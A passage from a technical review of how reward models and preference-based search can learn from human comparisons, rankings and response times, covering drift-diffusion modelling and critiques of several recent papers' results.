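- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with distances, in which people placed candidates in slots labelled from "terrible" to "excellent" and could leave gaps or put several in the same slot.

All six interfaces also offered an "I don't know" option. The last four appear to have shown four candidates at a time, since the reported time per round is about four times the time per candidate. The first four rounds used preset candidates. After that, people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

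Rating one candidate at a time did worst. It took more rounds than choosing between two, and a randomly picked rating session would be longer than a randomly picked choosing session about 60% of the time. The significance tests appear to treat each person's three sessions as independent, which makes this result look more certain than it is. With photos, people also took longer to rate one than to choose between two.

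Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances, except where quick decisions matter most. The table compares this method with pairwise choice. Its times and numbers of rounds are typical values implied by their statistical models.

| | Summaries, pairwise | Summaries, ranking with distances | Photos, pairwise | Photos, ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 40 s | 67 s | 7 s | 22 s |
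| Rounds | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Satisfaction, out of 100 | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |
| How clear people felt their feedback was, out of 100 | 76 | 75 | 69 | 83 |
| Learned utility, relative to ranking with distances | +0.229 | 0 | −0.170 | 0 |

Pairwise choice was significantly faster per round in both tasks. Ranking with distances made people feel significantly clearer about their feedback on photos, but not on summaries. The number of rounds and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

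Learned utility is the program's estimate of how much the person values the candidates. Ou and colleagues write that ranking with distances beat pairwise choice and both other kinds of ranking on this measure in both tasks. Their table supports this only for photos. For summaries, pairwise choice scored higher than ranking with distances, and the other two rankings did not differ significantly from it. This reading assumes that ranking with distances is the baseline, as it is in the paper's other tables. If the signs run the other way, pairwise choice scored higher on photos and lower on summaries, so under either reading neither method scored higher on both tasks.

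Learned utility is also a poor way to compare interfaces. The program's utility estimates start near zero and move further from it as answers accumulate. A ranking gives the program more orderings per round than a single choice, so it can raise the best candidate's learned utility without producing a photo the person likes more.

The reported satisfaction scores have a similar problem. Ou and colleagues write that people who ranked summaries with ties were more satisfied than those who chose between pairs (73.67 against 63.75), but their statistical model estimates averages of about 59 for ranking and 69 for pairs.

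They also measured the results directly, for example by comparing summaries with a human-written one or measuring changes in a photo's brightness. Of 50 comparisons between ranking with distances and the other interfaces, four were significant at the 5% level, where two or three would be expected by chance.

The interfaces also used different search programs. The sliders used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, pairwise choice used EUBO, and the three rankings used an extended version of EUBO. Ou and colleagues checked that each program beat random search on test functions, but this doesn't show that the programs were equally good. Any difference between interfaces could therefore come partly from the search programs.

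People recorded more ties when ranking with distances than when choosing between two candidates, but each ranking of four candidates contains six pairs that could tie. When ranking, they tied about 17% of pairs for both summaries and photos. When choosing between two candidates, they tied 25% of pairs for summaries and 6% for photos. People who had to rank summaries without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could record ties, which suggests they used it as a substitute for a tie. The preference-based programs discarded both kinds of answer, so neither could improve the search.

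Ranking could still provide more information per minute than pairwise choice, especially for texts, if people rank as carefully as they compare. A ranking of four can provide as much information as about 3.8 comparisons, but it took only 1.7 times as long as a pairwise choice for summaries and about three times as long for photos. Ranking did not significantly reduce the number of rounds in this study, although the four compulsory rounds left little room for a difference. The same argument applies to rankings without distances, and neither Mantiuk and colleagues' experiment nor the summarisation results show a clear benefit from adding distances. A fairer test would give every interface the same total time and then ask people to compare the final results.

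## What the time taken to choose says about preference strength

People tend to choose faster when one option is much better than when the two are close, so response time is a clue to preference strength. A program can record it without asking people for anything more. Asking them to mark how strongly they prefer one option takes extra time, and it brought no clear benefit in the experiments by Mantiuk and colleagues or by Ou and colleagues.

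Response time is most useful when a person nearly always makes the same choice, because the choices then show hardly anything about preference strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that recommends one product at a time for the customer to buy or skip. Customers skip almost everything, so their choices barely distinguish a product they nearly bought from one they would never consider.

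### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, explains a choice and its timing by a single process:

1. The person takes in the two candidates. This non-decision time, which also covers the movement of the hand, is the same for every pair in the simplest version of the model.
2. The person starts weighing A against B. The evidence begins at zero, where positive values favour A and negative values favour B.
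3. The evidence changes at an average rate v, called the drift, which equals the utility gap uA − uB. Random noise also pushes it up and down, with a standard deviation of 1 after one second and √t after t seconds.
4. The person chooses A as soon as the evidence reaches +a, or B as soon as it reaches −a.

The number a is the decision threshold. A cautious person has a high threshold, and so takes longer and contradicts earlier answers less often. Noise matters most early in a decision. With a drift of 2, the evidence after a quarter of a second has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so it could easily favour the less preferred option.

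Two formulas follow from these steps:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. When the candidates are equally good, v is 0 and the mean decision time is at its maximum, a².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity α of 2a, so thresholds at +½ and −½ give the standard version, with α = 1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses these values to model people with different tastes. For any one pair, the model predicts the same distribution of decision times whether A or B wins. The decision time therefore adds information about the strength of the preference but not its direction, which the choice shows.

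The table shows the predictions for a threshold of 1. The mean choice is the average of all choices, with A scored as +1 and B as −1.

| Utility gap, v | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 s |

Increasing the gap from 2 to 3 raises A's win rate only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but it cuts the mean decision time by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 seconds. The standard deviation is 0.32 seconds at a gap of 2 and 0.19 seconds at a gap of 3, so a single decision time is a poor guide to the gap, and the program has to combine many answers.

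### Dividing choices by times

The mean choice divided by the mean decision time equals v/a. In the table, 0.964/0.482 = 2 and 0.995/0.332 = 3.

This works because there are two ways to calculate the average evidence at the moment of choice. Evidence builds up at v per second, so the average is v times the mean decision time. The evidence always ends at +a or −a, so the average is also a times the mean choice. Setting the two equal gives the ratio.

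Suppose someone picks A over B in ten out of ten trials, taking 4.8 seconds in total, and A over C in ten out of ten, taking 3.3 seconds. Dividing the number of choices for A by the total time gives 10/4.8 = 2.1 and 10/3.3 = 3.0, so the preference for A over C seems stronger than the preference for A over B. Without the times, the best Bradley–Terry estimate of both gaps is infinite.

Response times also help to separate strong preferences from careful judgement. Choices alone determine only av, the product of the threshold a and the gap v. A person with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1 chooses A 88.1% of the time, and so does a person with a gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. But the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. As Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) note in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, combining av from the choices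 with v/a from the ratio gives both v and a. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is still measured only relative to the noise.

### A linear regression in place of a logistic one

A search usually has too many candidates to measure every pair separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that utility is a weighted sum of a candidate's features. With choices alone, the program would estimate the weights by logistic regression, which fits the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. With times, it can use ordinary linear regression:

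1. For each pair, add up the choices, coded as +1 and −1, and divide by the total decision time.
2. Find the feature weights that best predict these ratios, giving more influence to pairs with more answers.

Suppose the value of a photo rises steadily with brightness and contrast over a small range of settings. One pair of photos differs by a step of brightness and has a ratio of 0.8. Another differs by a step of contrast and has a ratio of 0.3. A third differs by a step of both and has a ratio of 1.3, slightly more than the sum of the other two. If each pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting weights are 0.87 for brightness and 0.37 for contrast. These are the true weights divided by the threshold, a. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which photo is best, so the program can find the favourite without knowing a.

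How much decision times add depends on the size of the preference gap between the two options. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the information in an untimed choice is proportional to a² times the variance of the choice, where a is the decision threshold. That variance falls towards zero as the person becomes more consistent. When the same pair is asked about repeatedly, the corresponding figure for timed choices is the mean decision time, which falls much more slowly. At a gap of zero, both figures equal a², so the time adds nothing. At a threshold of 1, a timed choice is worth 1.8 untimed ones at a gap of 1, about 7 at a gap of 2 and 34 at a gap of 3.

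A program that uses only the choices, not the response times, could instead look for close pairs, where each choice is most informative. People take longer to answer these, but by the same formulas, a second spent choosing between equally good candidates still gives about seven times as much information as a second spent on a pair with a gap of 2. The harder problem is identifying close pairs in advance.

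Li, Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on random problems with ten candidates, five features and 50 comparisons. As they made the simulated preferences stronger, the method that used only choices found the best candidate more often at first. It then found it less often, even though the best candidate was further ahead, because almost every answer had become predictable. Choosing close pairs to compare helped, but the researchers gave that method the true preferences so that it could identify those pairs. The method that also used response times did best, especially when preferences were strong, and using the times did no harm when preferences were weak.

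### Simulations based on three datasets

They then used data from three experiments in which people chose food. In the first, each option was a gamble with equal chances of two foods. In the second, people said whether they preferred each snack to a fixed reference snack. In the third, they chose between two snacks. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data, and the last two columns show the resulting averages.

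| Experiment | People | Answers per person | Candidates in the search | Threshold, a | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gambles | 42 | 60 to 200 | 31 to 95 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Snack against a reference | 31 | 167 to 170 | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Snack against snack | 39 | 49 to 100 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

With the averages for the food gambles, the model predicts a response time of about 2.8 seconds for two equally good options. Thresholds in that experiment ranged from 0.72 to 2.47, so the most cautious person would take almost 12 times as long as the least cautious to decide between equal options, excluding non-decision time.

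Each fitted model then served as a simulated annotator. The search had a fixed amount of time, so quicker answers let it ask more questions. It divided the time into phases and dropped the candidates with the lowest estimated utility after each phase until one remained. The researchers ran 300 searches for each simulated annotator, method and time budget. On all three datasets, the search picked the wrong candidate less often when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. Seeking out close pairs did worse than either, now that the search had to guess which pairs were close.

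Using the total response time instead of the decision time made little difference, although the extra time distorts the ratios. With a threshold of 1 and a non-decision time of half a second, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 would give ratios of 0.60, 0.98 and 1.20. These are still in the right order, and the order matters most in a search for the best candidate. This distortion would matter more to a program that needs the actual preference strengths.

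The thresholds in these simulations are realistic, but the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly. The results therefore show how much response times can help if the model is right, but not how much they would help with real answers.

### When each pair appears only once

The ratio method needs several answers about each pair, but most datasets for training reward models contain each pair only once. Dividing each choice by its own response time gives a biased estimate, however many pairs are collected, because very quick answers produce very large ratios. With a threshold of 1 and a true gap of 2, these single-answer ratios average 2.93.

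One solution is to predict the mean decision time for each pair from the times for similar pairs. The program could then divide the choice by this prediction to estimate the gap, but any error in the prediction would carry over to the estimate. At a gap of 2, the mean choice is 0.964 and the true mean time is 0.482. If the prediction is 20% too low, at 0.386, the estimated gap is 2.5.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add a correction that makes the result less sensitive to such errors. For a threshold of 1, their training procedure minimises the average of

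(c − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

Here c is the choice, T is the recorded decision time, t is the predicted mean time for the pair, and r is the final estimate of the gap. The program gets a rough first estimate, r₀, from the choices alone. If the predicted time is too low, T − t is positive on average, and subtracting (T − t) × r₀ removes most of the error. With a first estimate of 1.8, the final estimate in the example becomes 2.05 instead of 2.5. The remaining error is small because it is the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

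Sawarni and colleagues proved two main guarantees, both of which assume the drift-diffusion model:

- If utility is a weighted sum of features, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the weights. With times, it grows only polynomially. Given enough data, the timed estimate is at least as precise for any threshold.
- For more flexible reward models, including neural networks, errors in the predicted times have only a second-order effect. Roughly speaking, halving these errors cuts their effect to a quarter.

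Their formula doesn't support their further claim that a mistaken non-decision time has only a second-order effect. If the program counts 0.1 seconds of non-decision time as decision time, the mistake raises both T and t, so it cancels out of the correction. The estimate in the example would be 0.964/0.582 = 1.66 instead of 2.

In one test, the researchers used random neural networks to generate the true utilities and trained the program on 2,000 pairs. They then measured how much utility it lost by picking the worse option in new pairs. Adding choice times and the correction to the choices lowered this loss by 14% to 20% across thresholds from 0.5 to 2.5. Most of that reduction came from the times. The correction lowered the loss by at most 6% compared with the simpler method, and did not reduce it at two of the eleven thresholds. Another test used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's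 preferences between generated pictures, but the researchers simulated both the choices and the times.

Echenique and colleagues avoid predicting decision times altogether. Their procedure minimises the average of

T × g² / 2 − c × g,

where g is the estimate of v/a. Suppose two pairs have the same utility gap, and the person picks A both times, once in 0.3 seconds and once in 0.7. The separate ratios are 3.3 and 1.4, which average 2.4. The formula instead gives its lowest value at g = 2, the total of the choices divided by the total time. It therefore combines answers in the right way even when no pair appears twice.

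For utilities that are weighted sums of features, they proved that the expected squared error in the estimated gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of answers, even if some features hardly vary in the data. In the basic drift-diffusion model, the formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the recorded choices and times most probable. With enough data, Sawarni and colleagues' method can't be more precise in that model.

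The method also allows for people who begin a comparison leaning towards one side. Such leanings can explain why errors are sometimes faster than correct answers, which the basic model rules out. As long as the leanings average to zero, the mean choice divided by the mean time is still v/a. If someone consistently leaned towards the right-hand photo, the ratio would no longer equal v/a, but randomly swapping the photos' positions would correct this.

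Echenique and colleagues tested their method on choices and response times from 100 people, who chose between some money immediately and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict about 40 more. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without them. That is about one fewer error in every 80 choices, but it is more persuasive than the larger gains in simulations because the response times came from real people.

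The model predicted the times less well than the choices. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which the researchers present as a sign of accuracy. If the model were right, only about 80% should have fallen in that range, so the real times varied less than it predicted. One possible reason is that their version leaves out non-decision time and so treats a fairly constant delay as part of the decision.

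### Whether people slow down on close pairs

Many experiments have found that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that this holds for many kinds of choice. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people make 70 choices about how to divide money with someone else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1. The researchers estimated each person's utilities and found that people chose faster when the gap in utility between the options was larger. When they compared choices with similar gaps, the difference in speed between selfish and generous choices disappeared. Selfish choices had been faster overall because more of the questions had a selfish option that people clearly preferred,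 so their speed does not show that selfishness is instinctive.

The same pattern appeared in 41 people who chose between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. These results fit the model's prediction that speed depends on how much the two options differ in value, not on which one is chosen. They also show that a quick answer isn't necessarily thoughtless.

Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked people to choose between famous names, films and places. Students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and l'Hôpital, and 89% chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, which split them 59% to 41%. Across all pairs, more even splits correlated strongly with slower responses, although the paper gives the correlation as 0.84 in one place and 0.74 in another. An even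 split is only a rough sign of weak individual preferences, because half the students might strongly prefer one film and half the other.

Response time can stop indicating preference strength if the interface controls when people answer. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, people chose faster when the utility gap was larger, both with unlimited time and under time pressure. When they had to wait ten seconds before answering, the relationship was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. Many had probably decided before the ten seconds were up, so the recorded time no longer showed how long they took to decide. A program that disables its buttons for a few seconds to make people read more carefully could lose the same information.

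The threshold may also change during a single decision. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) showed in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* that the best strategy is to require less evidence as time passes, because a slow decision suggests that the options are about equally good and that choosing the wrong one would matter little. If people do this, close pairs have a lower effective threshold than easy ones, and the ratio overstates small gaps relative to large ones.

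A quick answer can also come from someone who isn't trying. Wang and Zaman gave their polls to 164 online workers and 42 supervised students. The workers answered in 2.1 seconds on average, against 3.2 for the students, and their choices were closer to random. The correlation between even splits and slow responses was also weaker among the workers, though the paper gives two conflicting figures for it, 0.55 and 0.35.

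In the drift-diffusion model, hasty answers correspond to a low threshold. Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 at a utility gap of 1 lowers the chance of choosing the better option from 88% to 73%, and the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds. The ratio of the average choice (coded +1 for the better option and −1 for the other) to the mean decision time doubles from 1 to 2, so the less careful person appears to have the stronger preference. This is harmless if one person gives all the answers with the same threshold, but it distorts data pooled from several people, or from one person whose threshold falls with tiredness.

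## Using response times from many people and complex tasks

The methods in the previous section mostly deal with one person at a time, but reward models pool answers from many people, who may want different things and care about them to different degrees. Each choice counts as one vote, whether the preference is slight or strong.

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A, with a utility gap of 1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. B's average utility is then higher by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If everyone has a decision threshold of 1, the first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second picks B 99.8% of the time. A therefore wins 53% of the comparisons, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices gives A a utility 0.06 higher than B's.

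More answers would not correct this. The second group already picks B almost every time, so its choices would hardly change if its gap grew from 3 to 30. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.06 would also produce 53%, so we can't tell from the choices which population made them.

### Weighting each choice by its speed

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that pooled choices do not in general determine a mixed population's average utility. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates by their average chance of winning, as the Borda rule does. A theorem by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang implies that, at a threshold of 5, the best candidate can have five times the average utility of the one selected using choices alone.

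Dividing the average choice by the average decision time doesn't solve the problem either. That ratio works for one person, but in a group it gives more influence to people who take longer, who tend to have weak preferences. In the example, it puts A ahead by 0.10.

Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice, coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, by a weight that depends on its decision time t:

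w(t) = Σ (c²/t − 1) exp(−c²/2t) / Σ ± c exp(−c²/2t).

Both sums run over c = a, 3a, 5a and so on, where a is the threshold. The signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. For quick answers, the weight is close to a/t − 1/a. The table shows the weights for a threshold of 1.

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9.0 |
| 0.2 s | 4.0 |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 |
| 1 s | 0.16 |
| 2 s | 0.004 |

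Echenique and colleagues proved that this is the only smooth weighting for which a person's average contribution exactly equals their gap v, for every v. The contributions in the example therefore average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which correctly puts B ahead by 0.6. One answer per person is enough, and the answers can be anonymous. If utility is a weighted sum of features, a linear regression fitted to the weighted choices gives the population's average feature weights.

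The program must also estimate the threshold. It relies mainly on the quickest answers, because over very short times the noise matters much more than the person's preference. It averages exp(−λt) over all the answers for a large λ, which gives the quickest ones the most weight, and does the same with 4λ. It then subtracts the logarithm of the second average from that of the first and divides by √(2λ). Using two values of λ cancels most of the error caused by the mix of preferences. In the example, where the true threshold is 1, unlimited data and λ = 28 would give an estimate of 0.97, compared with 0.76 from a single value of λ.

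### What the result assumes

The proof requires that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold, that the strength of preferences is bounded, and that people's preferences are unrelated to which pairs they receive. The shared threshold matters most, because it lets the program compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

Suppose instead that everyone has a gap of 1, but the 40% who prefer B are hasty and have a threshold of 0.5. The true average favours A by 0.2, and 64% of the pooled choices are also for A. The threshold estimate, which relies on the quickest answers, would settle near 0.5. The careful majority's slower choices would then get so little weight that their average gap would be estimated at about 0.1 instead of 1. With response times included, the method would therefore wrongly put B ahead by about 0.3.

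Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time, and discuss possible adjustments in an appendix. They also discuss non-decision time. If it causes the program to record a 0.2-second decision as 0.5 seconds, the choice loses three-quarters of its weight. Annotators who learned about the weighting could also gain influence by clicking faster.

### A test on choices about money

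Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and ten dollars later. They pooled the answers anonymously and used them to estimate the average weights people gave to money and delay. The estimate's cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them. These values correspond to angles of about 4 degrees and 6 to 7 degrees from the target.

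The improvement is small, and the target used to measure it is questionable. The researchers calculated the target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the weights. Under the drift-diffusion model, those weights are proportional to the person's threshold as well as their preferences, so careful people count for more in the average. In the test, adding response times moved the estimate closer to this average, which may differ from the population's true average preference.

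Echenique and colleagues' 2025 paper had already used data from the same experiment. Its formula works with any model that predicts the ratio of average choice to average response time, such as a race model, in which evidence for each candidate accumulates separately and the first candidate to reach the threshold is chosen. Unlike the drift-diffusion model, race models can also handle choices among three or more candidates. But using response times with a model that fits badly can be worse than ignoring them. The race model tested in the paper mispredicted 12.2% of choices, compared with 7.5% for a drift-diffusion model that ignored response times.

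Including response times also changed the estimates of what people wanted, with the drift-diffusion model estimating more patience for almost 90% of participants.

### Adapting to a new person

A system that is supposed to suit each user should not average people's preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes a network that reads a few of a new person's comparisons and predicts their next choice without retraining. The researchers found that the network could adapt poorly to people unlike those in its training data, and that using response times helped.

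The theory covers a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It summarises a person by averaging their choices multiplied by the feature differences between the candidates, then applies a fixed linear conversion to get the person's weights. If the candidates always differ by one unit of a single feature, a person who gives that feature a weight of 1 has an average choice of 0.46, and a person who gives it a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. To recover these weights, the network would have to multiply the first average by 2.2 and the second by 4.1, but it uses the same multiplier for everyone. With several features, the resulting errors can change which candidate the network predicts the person will prefer. Dividing average choices by average response times gives values proportional to the weights, so one conversion works for everyone.

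The paper's theorem covers only this simplified network, although the paper concludes that adaptation from choices alone is impossible even for expressive networks. If a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights from enough varied comparisons. The limitation comes from how the network uses the choices, and a different network might not have it.

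The table shows how often the networks predicted choices correctly. The simulated groups labelled "unfamiliar" had preferences drawn from a different distribution than those of the training groups. In the food experiment, the researchers held out a few of the 42 participants and gave the network 16 example comparisons.

| Test | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified network, familiar simulated groups | 93.6% | 87.8% |
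| Simplified network, unfamiliar simulated groups | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, familiar simulated groups | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2, unfamiliar simulated groups | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-2, held-out people choosing food gambles | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the simulations, response times improved predictions for unfamiliar groups but made them slightly worse for familiar ones. The food result is encouraging because real people gave the answers, although the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points with only four example comparisons.

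The ratio of choice to response time is unreliable for a single answer, so the theory averages it over several annotators who share the same preferences and judge the same pairs. To learn about one new user, a service would first have to find other people with the same preferences. The researchers also acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

### What else the clock records

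In the experiments with snacks and money, people could take in the options at a glance. Comparing two chatbot responses means reading them first, which can take much longer than the decision. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people judging texts spent an average of 73 seconds per page on material from Reddit and 51 seconds on chats. These times included reading, a comprehension check and any time spent looking back at the user's earlier messages.

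Dividing by the number of words doesn't make such times comparable. People spent 0.185 seconds per word on the Reddit pages and 0.125 on the chats, so length alone does not explain the difference. The median times were also well below the averages, at 51 to 53 seconds for Reddit, which means some visits were very long. People may have found those texts difficult or taken a break.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded the reading itself. They asked 300 people to compare pairs of language-model responses, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred, and people moved the mouse over it to read, so the program could measure how long they spent on each word.

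Two annotators read more slowly when they disagreed about a pair (338 milliseconds per word) than when they agreed (315). This is consistent with close pairs taking longer, but the effect is weak. A rough calculation from the reported test suggests that reading would be slower in a randomly chosen case of disagreement than in a randomly chosen case of agreement only about 53% of the time. Disagreement, like an even split, is also only a rough sign that a pair is close.

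Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. When people re-read, they most often went back to the response they eventually chose, perhaps to check it. Both habits add to the total response time, so a longer time may indicate either care or indecision.

It is also unclear when to start timing the decision. People skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected, which suggests that they often decided partway through. Timing only after they have read both responses would miss those decisions, but any earlier start would include reading time.

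### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank*, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in December 2025, tries to avoid these problems by using only the order of response times within small groups of similar comparisons. It works as follows:

1. The program groups comparisons by annotator and by text length, so that it doesn't compare a fast reader with a slow one or a short text with a long one.
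2. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from quickest to slowest. It treats the quickest choice as the strongest preference.
3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a utility gap of zero to the end of the list.
4. It trains the reward model to predict gaps that match this order, using the Plackett–Luce model for rankings.

Suppose an annotator made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model currently puts the winners ahead by 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of this order is

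e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1),

or about 16%. If the model had assigned the same three gaps in reverse, the probability would be 4%, so training would push the gaps towards the order of the times. The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, which encourages the model to put every winner ahead of its loser. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the program can mix timed and untimed answers.

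Using only the order of response times also limits the effect of interruptions. A ten-minute break moves a comparison to the bottom of its list, but so would any pause long enough to make it the slowest.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators in five groups that worked at very different speeds. The method needed only 61% to 83% of the training data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The datasets were tiny, with at most 50 training comparisons. The gain depended on how closely response times tracked preferences. With 50 comparisons, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.1% when the simulation had no noise, but only from 76.3% to 77.7% when the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model.

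Grouping was essential, as accuracy in the drift-diffusion simulation fell to 69.9% when the researchers put everyone into a single list. The paper's text describes this version as slightly better than the baseline, but its tables show it did worse than Bradley–Terry in all three simulations. Shuffling the times reduced accuracy further, to 67.2%, so misleading times were worse than none.

### The test on MultiPref

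Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset in which annotators often disagreed about language-model responses. They grouped comparisons by annotator and by text length, which they split into eight ranges, and limited each list to two comparisons because the response times were noisy. They also tried ordering comparisons by how strongly annotators said they preferred the winner, and by how much each pair's four annotators agreed. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

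| How the method ordered comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No order (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| At random | 47.7 |
| Stated strength of preference | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Response times lowered the score by about five points, as did a random order. Agreement raised it by 3.0 points. The 0.6-point gain from stated strength was not statistically significant.

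On held-out MultiPref comparisons, using response times raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%, but using a random order instead raised it to 72.2%. The gain therefore came from the training method, which seems to reduce overfitting, not from the times. Training the ordinary model for two passes through the data instead of three gave higher accuracy than either, at 74.2%.

The method's success with annotator agreement shows that it can use a good measure of preference strength, but agreement is expensive to collect. With it, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotators, so the total number of answers was nearly three times as high. The comparison doesn't show whether the money is better spent on four opinions per pair or on one opinion per pair for four times as many pairs.

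Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because MultiPref's times covered the whole form. Besides choosing a response, annotators rated its helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, said how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. Someone with an easy choice might still have spent a long time explaining it.

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by timing the choice separately on the same pairs. Small groups may also have contributed. Removing ties and the test set left each annotator with only about 25 comparisons, or roughly three in each range of lengths. Two texts in the same range can still take very different times to read. De Langis and colleagues timed the reading alone and still found only a weak link with agreement, so a simpler form might help less than Kaufmann and colleagues hope.

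### When recording times is likely to pay

Response times are most promising in searches where one person makes many quick choices between candidates they can see at a glance, such as versions of a photo. Reading speed then hardly matters, and the person's threshold should stay fairly steady, at least within a short session. Response times help less when the search already compares close pairs.

The case for using response times is much weaker when comparisons of long texts are pooled across people. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, and MultiPref's times include more than the choice itself. No one appears to have published a test in which separately timed choices improved a reward model for language-model responses. The public data from de Langis and colleagues would allow a first attempt, although reading with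 a mouse is slower than normal reading.

A team that wants to use response times should record when the texts appear and when the annotator chooses, and put any further questions on a later page. It should also keep an identifier for each annotator, even an anonymous one, so that the program can compare each response time with the same person's others. Repeating some pairs on another day would show whether people reverse their slow choices more often than their quick ones. If they don't, the times are probably a poor measure of how strong a preference is. Before using the times in training, the team can fit one reward model with the real times, one with shuffled times and one with none, and keep the times only if the first model predicts new comparisons better than the other two.

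## What fatigue does to choices over a session

A person who has been comparing photos for half an hour may not choose as they did in the first minute. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but there are others:

- Boredom is a loss of interest. It can set in within minutes, and a more interesting task may end it at once, whereas a tired person needs rest.
- Learning makes later answers better. People get used to the screen and find out which differences matter to them.
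- A changed goal, such as deciding that a photo should look moody, makes later answers different without making them worse.
- Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions worsens later ones. It goes further than ordinary tiredness because it usually predicts which way choices will shift, towards the easiest, safest or most familiar option.

Tiredness itself might make a person settle for less evidence before choosing, or take in less evidence per second. In the drift-diffusion model, the first is a lower decision threshold and the second is a lower drift rate. The table shows what each explanation would most naturally predict.

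| Explanation | Speed | Consistency | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness with a lower threshold | Faster | Lower | None |
| Tiredness with poorer attention | Slower | Lower | None |
| Boredom | Faster | Lower | None |
| Learning | Faster | Higher | Towards features the person overlooked at first |
| Changed goal | Slower for a while | Late answers contradict early ones but agree with each other | Towards the new goal |
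| Decision fatigue | Faster | Higher or lower | Towards a default |

Faster answers could mean that someone is tired, bored or getting better at the task. Consistent answers don't always reflect someone's preferences either, since a tired person may have started clicking the left-hand photo every time.

### Evidence from judges, doctors and nurses

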